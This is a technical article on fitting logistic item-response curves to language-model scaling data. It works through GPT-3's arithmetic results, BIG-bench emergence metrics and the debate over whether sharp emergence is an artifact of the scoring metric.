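# Logistic item-response curves for emergent capabilities in language models: difficulty, discrimination and the evidence on sharp or gradual emergence

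## The logistic response curve and what its parameters mean for a language model

An item-response curve plots the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly against the test-taker's ability. Psychometricians developed the mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s for school and aptitude tests. Researchers now fit the same curve to language models, often using model size in place of a student's ability. Some capabilities are absent in small models and present in large ones, and the curve describes this change with two numbers, the size at which the capability appears and how abruptly it appears.

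A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on numerical weights that are adjusted in training, and the number of weights is its parameter count, N. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, to relate knowledge to size. Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For the transformer, the design behind practically all current language models, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the standard estimate C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens.

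Loss is the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions. Lower is better, and loss falls smoothly with scale. The usual formula, which appears in *Power Lines* (2025), adds a constant floor, a term that shrinks as a power of N and a term that shrinks as a power of D. Users care less about loss than about what a model can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark scores do not always change as smoothly as loss.

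### Three logistic models from test theory

The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), rises in an S from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at x = 0. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch built the simplest test model on it in 1960. A test-taker has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty b, and the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL, the probability of success depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty, which is the item's only parameter. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, derives that the ratio of two test-takers' odds of success (successes per failure) on the same item is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), whatever the item. A comparison of two test-takers therefore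 does not depend on which questions they got.

Every 1PL curve is equally steep, and real tests contradict that. Allan Birnbaum, in the 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*, looked at five tests and a sample of 3,805 examinees, and at how strongly success on each item went with the total score. The correlations varied from item to item at least five times as much as sampling error alone would produce. The two-parameter model (2PL) therefore gives each item a discrimination a as well, which multiplies the gap:

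P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, van der Linden traces this structure to Frederic Lord in 1952, although Lord used the cumulative normal curve where later authors use the logistic. The choice hardly matters, because the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere once a factor of 1.7 puts them on the same scale. Some authors include the 1.7 in the formula, so anyone comparing published discriminations should check for it.

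Birnbaum's chapter also dealt with guessing. A test-taker who knows nothing still gets about one four-option question in four right. Suppose that an examinee knows the answer with the probability that the 2PL gives, and otherwise guesses, with a chance c of guessing right. Adding the two routes to a correct answer gives the three-parameter model (3PL):

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Birnbaum did not require the account of knowing and guessing to be true, and the formula can fit well where that account is false. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) applied the idea to artificial agents, with simulated environments as the items, well before large language models existed.

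Difficulty, b, has the same units as ability, θ. When θ = b, the success rate is (1 + c)/2, halfway between the chance level, c, and a ceiling of 1. For a four-option question, that is 0.625. Accuracy on a multiple-choice item therefore crosses 50% at an ability below the item's difficulty, and the two points are easy to confuse.

Discrimination, a, is the steepness of the curve per unit of ability. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is a(1 − c)/4, so guessing flattens it. With c = 0.25, the slope is three quarters of what the same a would produce on a free-response question. As a grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, with success at chance level below b and certain above it. A capability that switched on at an exact model size would have this curve.

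The chance level c is a probability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) sets it to one over the number of options. Van der Linden notes that estimates of c in human tests tend to be slightly lower than that.

### Parameter count in place of ability

In an ordinary test, ability θ can't be observed directly, so the statistician estimates it from the answers along with the item parameters, and sets the zero and unit of its scale by convention. Replacing θ with uθ + v, b with ub + v and a with a/u leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A discrimination of 2 can therefore be interpreted only if the unit is stated. Birnbaum pointed out that with a single item, one can even choose almost any rising curve and define the ability scale to match.

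Kearns removes this freedom by replacing θ with ln N, the natural logarithm of parameter count. An example from van der Linden shows why this helps. He gave 214 students in Amsterdam 32 statements about everyday experience, such as "I bump my head quite often", and fitted the 2PL to their answers, which produced a scale of body height from the answers alone. With tape-measure readings, he could have placed the statements on a scale in centimetres. Parameter count is a similar outside measurement for language models. It sets each model's horizontal position independently of the test, so data can contradict the assumed shape of even one item's curve.

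Write N50 for the midpoint size, the difficulty stated as a parameter count, so that b = ln N50. The exponential in the 3PL then becomes a power of N/N50, and rearranging gives

(P − c) / (1 − P) = (N / N50)^a

The left side is the odds of success above chance. Under Birnbaum's interpretation, these are the odds that the model knows the answer. Doubling the parameter count multiplies the odds by 2^a, which is 2 when a = 1 and 8 when a = 3.

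With a = 1 and c = 0 the formula reduces to P = N/(N + N50). Rasch himself wrote his model in this form, with a ratio of positive quantities in place of a difference. Drawn against N itself, this curve has no S in it at all. It climbs fastest at the smallest sizes and flattens from there on. The long flat start, which makes a capability look absent and then sudden, comes in this case entirely from the logarithmic axis. (When a is greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped on both axes.)

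A more concrete measure of steepness is the 10-90 range, the factor by which N must grow to take a model from 10% to 90% of the way between chance and ceiling. The odds above chance are 1/9 at 10% of the way and 9 at 90%. The odds therefore grow 81-fold, which requires N to grow by a factor of 81^(1/a). That factor is 81 for a = 1, 9 for a = 2 and 3 for a = 4. The range does not depend on c or on the base of the logarithm. Discrimination does depend on the base, so the same curve has an a about 2.3 times as large when plotted against log₁₀ N instead of ln N.

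The meaning of P depends on the item. For a single question, P is the share of correct answers when the same model answers it many times. Human testing has no equivalent because people remember the question, but a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer it afresh each time. For a whole task, P is the expected share of its questions that the model gets right. To apply the formula to tasks, Kearns has to assume that all the questions in a task are equally hard. If they are not, the average curve rises more gradually than the curves for the individual questions.

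### A worked example

Take a four-option item (c = 0.25) with a midpoint size of 10 billion parameters. At exactly 10 billion the success rate is 0.625 whatever the discrimination. Elsewhere the two values of a part ways:

| Parameters | N / N50 | Success rate, a = 1 | Success rate, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.251 |
| 5 billion | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 20 billion | 2 | 0.750 | 0.917 |
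| 100 billion | 10 | 0.932 | 0.999 |

With a = 1, the 10-90 range runs from 1.1 billion to 90 billion parameters. With a = 3, it runs from 4.8 billion to 20.8 billion, a factor of 4.3. Moving from 5 billion to 20 billion parameters would therefore bring a useful gain if a = 1, but a jump from near chance to near mastery if a = 3.

Suppose the developer had trained only the smallest and largest of these models. They would score 0.318 and 0.932 under the curve with a = 1, and 0.251 and 0.999 under the other. Either pair would suggest that the capability appeared somewhere between the two sizes. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 0.25 is about 0.04, so even with a = 1 the 1-billion model would be hard to tell from random guessing. The developer would need models of intermediate size to distinguish the two curves.

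The same arithmetic limits what any widely spaced series of models can show. If model size grows tenfold at each step, and accuracy on an item goes from below 10% to above 90% of the way from floor to ceiling between two neighbouring models, then 10^a must be at least 81, so the discrimination a is at least 1.9. The data give no upper limit, so a discrimination of 2 and a step function both fit.

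Even with more models, discrimination is hard to estimate precisely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a 2PL fit in which language models are the test-takers, prompts are the items and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The researchers fitted the model twice on random splits of the data, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first fit, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The figure was 28% on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so much of the items' apparent steepness was due to chance. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. The fit also had to estimate the models' abilities, which a curve in ln N does not require. But a curve in ln N is often fitted to only a handful of model sizes, and picking the sharpest of many tasks can overstate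 steepness in the same way.

### How the slope changes with the axis

The relationship between parameter count and ability varies from one model family (models of different sizes that share a training recipe) to another. Ruan and colleagues measured capability from standard benchmarks and found that within a family it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9), with a different slope and intercept for each family. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, report the same linear relationship for ability estimated with item-response models.

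Where compute rises as a fixed power of N, the line carries over to parameter count. Write it as θ = k ln N + m, where k is the rate at which the family turns size into ability and m is its head start. Substituting this into the 3PL turns the exponent a(θ − b) into ak(ln N − (b − m)/k). Against ln N, then, the item has a slope of ak and a midpoint size of

N50 = exp((b − m)/k)

Both numbers depend on the model family as well as the item. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2 on the ability scale. In a family with k = 1, its slope per ln N is 2, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes a ninefold increase in size. In a family with k = 0.5, the slope is 1 and the rise takes an 81-fold increase. With the same questions and scoring, the first family's developer would probably call the capability sharp and the second's would call it gradual.

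A similar conversion applies to compute, but it depends on how much data each model received. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla study, concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Power Lines* puts the rule of thumb at about 20 tokens per parameter and notes that replications found similar results. If D grows in proportion to N, then C = 6ND grows as N squared, and ln C rises by two for each unit of ln N. The slope per ln N is therefore twice the slope per ln C, and the 10-90 range in compute is the square of the range in parameters. For the item above with a = 3, crossing that range takes 4.3 times the parameters and about 19 times the compute.

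Many families do not follow this rule. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published training runs, lists 2 trillion tokens for both the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2, and 18 trillion for both the 32-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5. When the token count is the same across a family, compute grows in proportion to N, so the slope per ln N equals the slope per ln C. For example, the 70-billion Llama 2 is ten times the size of the 7-billion version and took about ten times the compute (8.1 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.4 × 10²²).

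The conversion of the midpoint from parameters to compute also depends on the amount of training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a midpoint size of 10 billion parameters corresponds to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. At a fixed 2 trillion tokens, it corresponds to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times as much, although in practice the extra training would probably make a 10-billion-parameter model more able and so lower N50. It is therefore hard to compare the compute at which one study finds a capability with the parameter count at which another finds it, unless both report the amount of training data.

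### What the substitution assumes

Putting ln N on the axis assumes that ability has a single dimension. The Stanford chapter gives the standard counterexample, in which a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at coding beats a rival on some items and loses to it on others, so no single θ can order the two. Using parameter count is a stricter assumption, because it implies that any two models of equal size have equal success rates on every item, even if one learned mostly from computer code and the other from ordinary prose. There is fairly good evidence that one dimension works as an approximation. Ruan and colleagues found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores across 77 models, and three components for about 97%. But a single component still leaves out about a fifth of the variation, which is a lot when estimating how steeply performance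 on one particular task rises.

When a is positive, the logistic curve also never falls as model size increases, so it cannot fit a task on which mid-sized models score below small ones.

The weakest assumption is probably that size is a good proxy for ability. Kearns reviews two attempts to extract general capability factors from benchmark results. In the first, on 29 models, the factor that explained the most had a correlation of 0.70 with log parameter count, so size accounted for about half of its variance. In the second, on 591 models, size accounted for a quarter of the variance in a general factor.

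One problem is that an item's midpoint size depends on when the models were released. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) compares open models by the size that a reference model would need to match their scores, and estimates that capability per parameter doubles roughly every three months. On that trend, the midpoint size of a typical benchmark item would halve every three months, falling from 10 billion parameters to 625 million within a year. Part of the gain comes from longer training. The ratio of training data to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

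Parameter count is a reasonable axis for recall of obscure facts but a much poorer one for reasoning, where recent small models match older large ones. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, choosing facts that a model must store because it cannot reason its way to them. Accuracy followed the logarithm of parameter count closely (R² = 0.910), and across 100 dated models this relationship showed no significant drift over time, although the densing trend would have predicted a clear one. Li describes each tier with a logistic curve in log N, with its own midpoint and ceiling. Even for facts, a model's score gives its size only to within a factor of about three in either direction.

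That scatter tends to lower the fitted discrimination when models from different families or dates are pooled. Suppose accuracy on an item rises almost as a step in every family, but the step comes at 5 billion parameters in one family and at 20 billion in another. A single curve fitted to the pooled models would rise gradually between those two sizes. A gentle slope in pooled data is therefore weak evidence that the capability grows gradually within any one family.

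It is sometimes unclear which N to use, because a mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its weights for each token. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. These counts differ by a factor of 18, twice the factor that spans the 10-90 range of an item with a = 2. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total count predicted factual knowledge better than the active count did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), but this result may not carry over to other skills. Developers of the leading closed models publish neither count.

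## Three-digit addition and BIG-bench: the original case for sharp emergence

The idea that language models gain some capabilities abruptly became widely known in 2022, through a survey that drew mostly on results other groups had already published. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a plot of score against scale, scores for such an ability stay near chance up to a threshold and then rise well above chance. Because extrapolating from small models that all score at chance would not predict this rise, Wei, Tay and colleagues warned that further scaling might bring more surprises, including harmful ones.

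### The plots and the count of tasks

The main plots have training compute on the horizontal axis, and an appendix repeats them with parameter count. Several of the examples come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. On one of its arithmetic tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on it when shown a single worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

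An item was sometimes a single task and sometimes the average of the 57 subject tests in the benchmark MMLU. Wei and colleagues also included techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps. They counted it because it beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. That result concerns the gap between two response curves, so no single difficulty or discrimination describes it.

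Two of the survey's authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand to see how common the pattern was. They classed 67, about a third, as emergent, of which 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM. Another 58 tasks improved smoothly, and no model beat chance on 45. The remaining 40 did not fit these groups, for instance because they had too few questions or their scores did not follow model size. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, although arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, put the survey's whole catalogue at 137 abilities.

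These counts are weak evidence about steepness, because the definition sets no minimum slope and the models were far apart in size. DeepMind's Gopher family, for example, had no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. On MMLU, where chance is 25%, the smaller model scored around chance and the larger scored well above it. A logistic curve with a = 1 and a midpoint size of 280 billion would give 26.9% and 62.5% at those sizes. Plotted, these scores would look like a flat line followed by a jump, even though the curve's 10-90 range is 81-fold. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 depend on PaLM, which came in only three sizes, each about eight times the one before.

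Wei and colleagues recognized that the threshold for a task could vary between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. They suggested PaLM's better training data and its splitting of numbers into separate digits as possible reasons. In the notation of the previous section, PaLM's ability either rose faster with size or started higher, and either would lower N50.

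### A logistic curve for three-digit addition

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition are probably the most quoted example of a jump. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports accuracy for eight model sizes on 2,000 random problems. Each prompt contained 50 solved examples, and only an exact answer counted. The developers searched the training data for the test problems and found only 17, so memorised answers can't explain much of the rise. When the model was wrong, it had often failed to carry the one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

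A random guess would almost never be right, so c can be set to 0. The odds of success are then (N/N50)^a. They were 0.092 at 13 billion parameters and 4.10 at 175 billion, a 45-fold increase for a 13.5-fold increase in size. Discrimination is the ratio of the logarithms:

a = ln 44.7 / ln 13.5 ≈ 1.46

The largest model's score gives a midpoint size of N50 = 175 billion / 4.10^(1/1.46), or about 67 billion. The last column of the table shows this curve's prediction for each size.

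| Parameters | Correct out of 2,000 | Accuracy | Curve through the last two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% | 0.14% |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% | 0.32% |
| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% | 0.91% |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% | 3.4% |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% | 80.4% |

On this fit, the jump is a fairly gentle curve. Its 10-90 range spans a 20-fold increase in parameters, from about 15 billion to 300 billion, so even the largest GPT-3 had not reached the top. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the slope per unit of log compute is about the same as the slope per unit of log parameters.

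But the curve fits the 6.7-billion model badly, predicting 67 correct answers when there were 18. Between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the slope is much steeper, at a ≈ 3.5, with a standard error of about 0.4 from the limited number of problems. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 11.9% to 55.5% over the same interval, which gives nearly the same slope, a ≈ 3.4, and a midpoint of about 12 billion parameters. This is better evidence of a steep rise, because the 13-billion model is close to the midpoint. Both estimates depend on the same two models, though, so an unusually good or bad training run for either would distort both.

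No single logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits all the three-digit scores. The scores are consistent with either a gradual or a sudden rise between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, because there are none between those sizes. A curve with a = 3.5 that levels off at 80% passes almost exactly through the last three points, with its midpoint at 24 billion, but an instantaneous jump from 8% to 80% at any size in the gap would fit just as well.

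The three-digit addition results do support the warning about extrapolating from smaller models. A logistic curve fitted to the six smallest models has a slope of about 0.4 and forecasts roughly 4% accuracy for the 175-billion-parameter model. Extending the steeper slope between the 13-billion-parameter model and the next smaller one gives a forecast of more than 99%, while the actual accuracy was 80%.

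The midpoint also depends on the prompt. Without any solved examples, accuracy was 1.4% at 13 billion parameters and 34.2% at 175 billion. The same two-point calculation gives almost the same slope, a ≈ 1.4, but a midpoint of about 280 billion parameters, four times as large as with solved examples. Wei and colleagues listed three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, well below both midpoints, because they marked where accuracy starts to rise from near zero. For this item, that is about a fifth of the N50 with solved examples.

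*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already found that the loss on correct arithmetic answers fell smoothly with model size, and Wei and colleagues saw loss improve on six emergent tasks while accuracy was still flat. These findings led to the argument that the scoring method creates the jump in accuracy.

### Breakthroughness and linearity

BIG-bench's creators had their own way to pick out sudden improvements, with two formulas that *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. Put the models in order of size and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Linearity, L, and breakthroughness, B, are then

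L = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

B = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Linearity (L) and breakthroughness (B) both divide the total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring models. For eight models that improve by equal steps, both are 7. One large step inflates the mean square used in L, so linearity falls. B uses the median, which doesn't depend on how large that step is, so breakthroughness can grow without limit if most steps are tiny.

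GPT-3's eight scores on three-digit addition give L ≈ 2.9, close to the minimum of 2.6 for eight models whose scores never fall, and a breakthroughness of B ≈ 321. B is so large mostly because it divides a real improvement by the median step between models, which was only 0.25 percentage points, or five problems out of 2,000. Sampling error alone would produce steps of about that size. With only the three largest models, B falls to 1.6, below the 2 that an even rise would give, even though the jump from 8% to 80% is still there.

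Discrimination depends on how far apart the models are in ln N, whereas the BIG-bench formulas use only their order. A logistic curve with a = 1 and a midpoint of 67 billion parameters is about as gradual as any considered so far. Sampled at GPT-3's eight sizes, it would still have a breakthroughness of 37, because most of those models are far below the midpoint and the largest is far above the second largest. High breakthroughness mainly means that the rise was concentrated in a few of the steps between the tested sizes.

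For the same reason, a cut-off for "emergent" is hard to choose. Later work adopted a threshold of 100, which Berti and colleagues consider too strict. They suggest that values of B between 20 and 100 might qualify. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, yet B is only 8.5. B would be 3 for four models that improved evenly, so the same value of B means different things for families with different numbers of models.

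Berti and colleagues name figure-of-speech detection, identifying chemical elements and modified arithmetic as tasks with high breakthroughness. Wei and colleagues classed the first and third as emergent but listed the chemical elements task as improving smoothly. A task's label could thus depend on whether it came from a formula or from a person's reading of the curve, and perhaps on which models were included.

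The contrast between the two kinds of task also appears when accuracy is plotted against perplexity, the exponential of the loss on held-out text, instead of model size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plotted 12 tasks with linear scaling and 6 with breakthrough scaling this way. Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, while accuracy on the linear tasks climbed gradually. The researchers had selected the tasks for these patterns, which partly explains the difference in shape. The more informative result is that accuracy lined up with perplexity across models of different sizes, which makes loss a plausible substitute for parameter count as the measure of ability.

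### Forecasts from S-curves

An early attempt to forecast benchmark scores also used loss as the horizontal axis. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects a series of posts that began in 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared. In the first, Finnveden rescaled the scores of the eight GPT-3 models so that chance was 0 and the best achievable score was 1, then fitted both straight lines and logistic curves to them against the logarithm of loss. In the notation used here, θ is minus the logarithm of loss. Finnveden avoided parameter count because all eight models had seen the same amount of text, which was more than the small ones needed under the scaling rules of the time. A trend in size would therefore have understated what larger, well-trained models could gain.

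Most benchmark categories improved at similar rates and in roughly straight lines over the range of the data. The exceptions were arithmetic, word unscrambling, and ANLI, a set of logical-inference questions written to fool earlier models. Scores on these three barely moved until the very end of the range. Finnveden argued that arithmetic and unscrambling followed this pattern because they are narrow tasks, on which a model does well once it has found the trick.

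The exceptions also affected average accuracy across all benchmarks, which the GPT-3 paper had shown rising faster at the largest model. Arithmetic supplied ten of the benchmarks, while the average category had about four and a half. When Finnveden weighted the categories equally, the acceleration became much weaker. An average over dozens of benchmarks can therefore look sharper or smoother depending on how many of them improve suddenly.

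Finnveden extrapolated the curves and judged that near-optimal scores would more likely than not require 100,000 to a million times more training compute. The forecast was shaky, as Finnveden acknowledged, because an S-curve's midpoint is hard to locate without several data points beyond it, and few of the benchmarks had any.

PaLM provided a test in 2022. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden left the curves as fitted to GPT-3 and added the new model's scores:

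- The average was on trend, as were common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.
- SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was above trend.
- Text completion, question answering and Winograd tasks, which ask what a pronoun refers to, were below it.
- ANLI improved a great deal, though by no more than an S-curve would allow.

Google had not published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred the model's horizontal position from its size and training data. Two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the old curves, so "on trend" is a slightly disappointing result. The post's commentary does not mention arithmetic or unscrambling.

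By 2023 the Chinchilla study had changed the estimates of how loss depends on model size and data. Finnveden updated the axis to match, and the same scores then predicted faster progress, even without new models. PaLM-2's size was known only from a press leak, and its average score was slightly above or below the trend, depending on how efficiently Google had used its compute. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the forecast on grade-school science questions, matched it on everyday common sense, and fell short on a pronoun task and on reading comprehension with arithmetic. Its average across the four was again on trend.

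This is a respectable record for such a simple method, but it is mostly a record of predicting averages, which can follow an S-curve even if the individual tasks jump at different points. Of the three exceptions from 2020, only ANLI had a follow-up. Its large gain with PaLM is consistent with a curve that had just begun to rise, but one more model on the rising part of the curve is not enough to determine how steep it is.

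## Scoring the same answers differently: is sharpness produced by the metric?

GPT-3's developers gave credit on three-digit addition only when the whole answer was right. With partial credit, the same answers would have produced a different curve. In their survey, Wei and colleagues accepted that exact-match scoring can make a series of small gains look like one sudden gain. But they thought this was an incomplete explanation at best, because performance also jumped on many classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

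Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical model and tested it. They define emergent abilities by sharpness and unpredictability, which is stricter than the 2022 definition. They claim that the reported jumps mostly come from the researcher's choice of metric, while the models' outputs change smoothly with size.

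### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

The model starts from the smooth fall of loss with size. Suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer is a power of parameter count, (N/N₀)^(−g), where N₀ is a constant and g is positive. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token, so the success rate per token is

p = exp(−(N/N₀)^(−g))

The probability p of getting a single token right climbs gradually towards 1. An answer of L tokens (L is length here, not the linearity of the previous section) can be scored in two ways. Token edit distance counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and its expected value is roughly L(1 − p). Exact match requires every token to be right, which has probability p^L if errors are independent. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected number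 of wrong tokens from 2.5 to 0.5 and raises the exact-match rate from 3% to 59%.

Multiple-choice questions have short answers, so they need a different argument. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a tiny shift in probabilities can change the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score changes gradually as the probabilities change, because it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

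Schaeffer and colleagues argue that two other things make emergence look sharper than it is. A test with few questions can't detect a very low success rate, so small models appear to have no ability. Researchers also usually test few large models, so the rise in performance happens between the sizes they tested.

### What a longer answer does to difficulty and discrimination

Putting the formula for p into p^L gives the response curve for exact match:

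P = exp(−L(N/N₀)^(−g))

Success reaches one half when L(N/N₀)^(−g) equals ln 2, so the midpoint size is

N50 = N₀(L / ln 2)^(1/g)

Rewriting the curve in terms of N50 removes L and N₀ altogether:

P = 2^(−(N50/N)^g)

On a logarithmic axis, the curve therefore has the same shape for answers of every length, and length only shifts it sideways. Making an answer ten times longer increases its difficulty by multiplying the midpoint size by 10^(1/g). The slope at the midpoint, per unit of ln N, is (g ln 2)/2. A logistic curve with c = 0 has slope a/4 there, so the equivalent discrimination is a = 2g ln 2, or about 1.39g, regardless of answer length.

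*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives the same factor from a slightly different assumption, a power-law bound on the error rate. In its version, an answer with k independent fields needs k^(1/g) times the scale that a one-field answer needs to reach the same score.

The curve is a double exponential in ln N and is asymmetric. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% requires increasing model size by a factor of 3.3^(1/g), and going from 50% to 90% requires a further factor of 6.6^(1/g). The full 10-90 range is 21.9^(1/g), close to the 23.8^(1/g) of the logistic with the same midpoint slope. The lower tail is much thinner than the logistic's. With g = 1, a model a tenth of the midpoint size succeeds 0.1% of the time, compared with 4% for the matching logistic.

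If length does not affect discrimination, why does the exact-match plot look more sudden? Take N₀ = 1 billion and g = 0.5, and apply the formulas to the four GPT-3 sizes that Schaeffer and colleagues were able to query:

| Parameters | One token right | All five tokens right | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 18% | 0.02% | 4.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 42% | 1.2% | 2.9 |
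| 6.7 billion | 68% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 175 billion | 93% | 69% | 0.4 |

The one-token scores rise steadily, while the five-token scores start flat and then leap. Yet both curves have the same very gentle discrimination, 0.69, and a 10-90 range of almost 480-fold. Only their midpoints differ, at 2.1 billion parameters for one token and 52 billion for five. The five-token scores seem to leap because three of the four models fall below the midpoint, where the curve is nearly flat, and the last model is 26 times as large as the one before it.

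Whether exact match gets steeper with answer length depends on the horizontal axis. It does when plotted against the per-token success rate p, where the slope at half height is 1 for one token and 2.9 for five. But p flattens as it approaches 1, so the same gain in p requires larger and larger increases in model size. The two effects cancel exactly when exact match is plotted against ln N, so the curve is equally steep at every length.

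GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check of the double exponential. Fitted through the two largest models, it has g ≈ 0.93 and predicts 20 correct answers from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which gave 18. A logistic through the same two points predicts 67. The steep stretch between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters is therefore compatible with a gentle rise overall (a ≈ 1.3). But the double exponential does worse elsewhere. It predicts almost no correct answers from the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which gave 15. Between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, g is also about twice as large for two-digit addition as for three-digit addition, although a shorter answer should change only the midpoint.

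### When token errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the look of the published plots. How far off the approximation is depends on how mistakes cluster. If each of five tokens is right 80% of the time, independence implies an exact-match rate of 33%. The actual rate would be 80% if the mistakes always occurred together in the same answers, and zero if no two mistakes ever fell in the same answer.

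The formula can hold even if the tokens are not independent. When a model samples each token from its own probabilities, the chance of producing the whole correct answer is exactly exp(−total loss), provided that each token's loss is measured given the correct earlier tokens. The formula still requires the total loss to fall as a single power of N. If some tokens are harder than others but all improve with the same exponent g, the curve keeps its shape and only N50 changes.

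Discrimination does change if the dependence between tokens changes with model size. Larger models might, for example, learn a procedure such as carrying, which makes all the digits come out right together. The answer would then behave like fewer independent tokens as N grows. If the effective number of tokens falls as N^(−h) over the range of interest, the discrimination becomes 1.39(g + h). A long answer would then have a steeper curve than a single token, and the extra steepness would reflect something the models had learned.

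### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested three predictions on GPT-3 by having it multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

- *Changing the metric should remove the jump.* Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly at the largest model. Token edit distance on the same outputs improved gradually.
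- *More test questions should reveal ability in small models.* With additional questions, every model had an accuracy above chance.
- *Length should have a predictable effect.* Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

The third result is probably the most informative, because it tests the form of the model as well as the smoothness of a line. The first is weaker, because four models with a 26-fold gap between the two largest can't show much about smoothness on any metric.

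Berti and colleagues also point out that the edit-distance curves have visible irregularities, and that the claimed match with the mathematical model comes without error bounds or a statistical test. They doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is one token away but wrong by 7,000. They also object that the plot showing small models above chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look unremarkable. They are right about steepness, since accuracy still rises a great deal between the last two models. But the logarithmic axis shows that the smaller models' success rates were not zero, which matters for forecasting.

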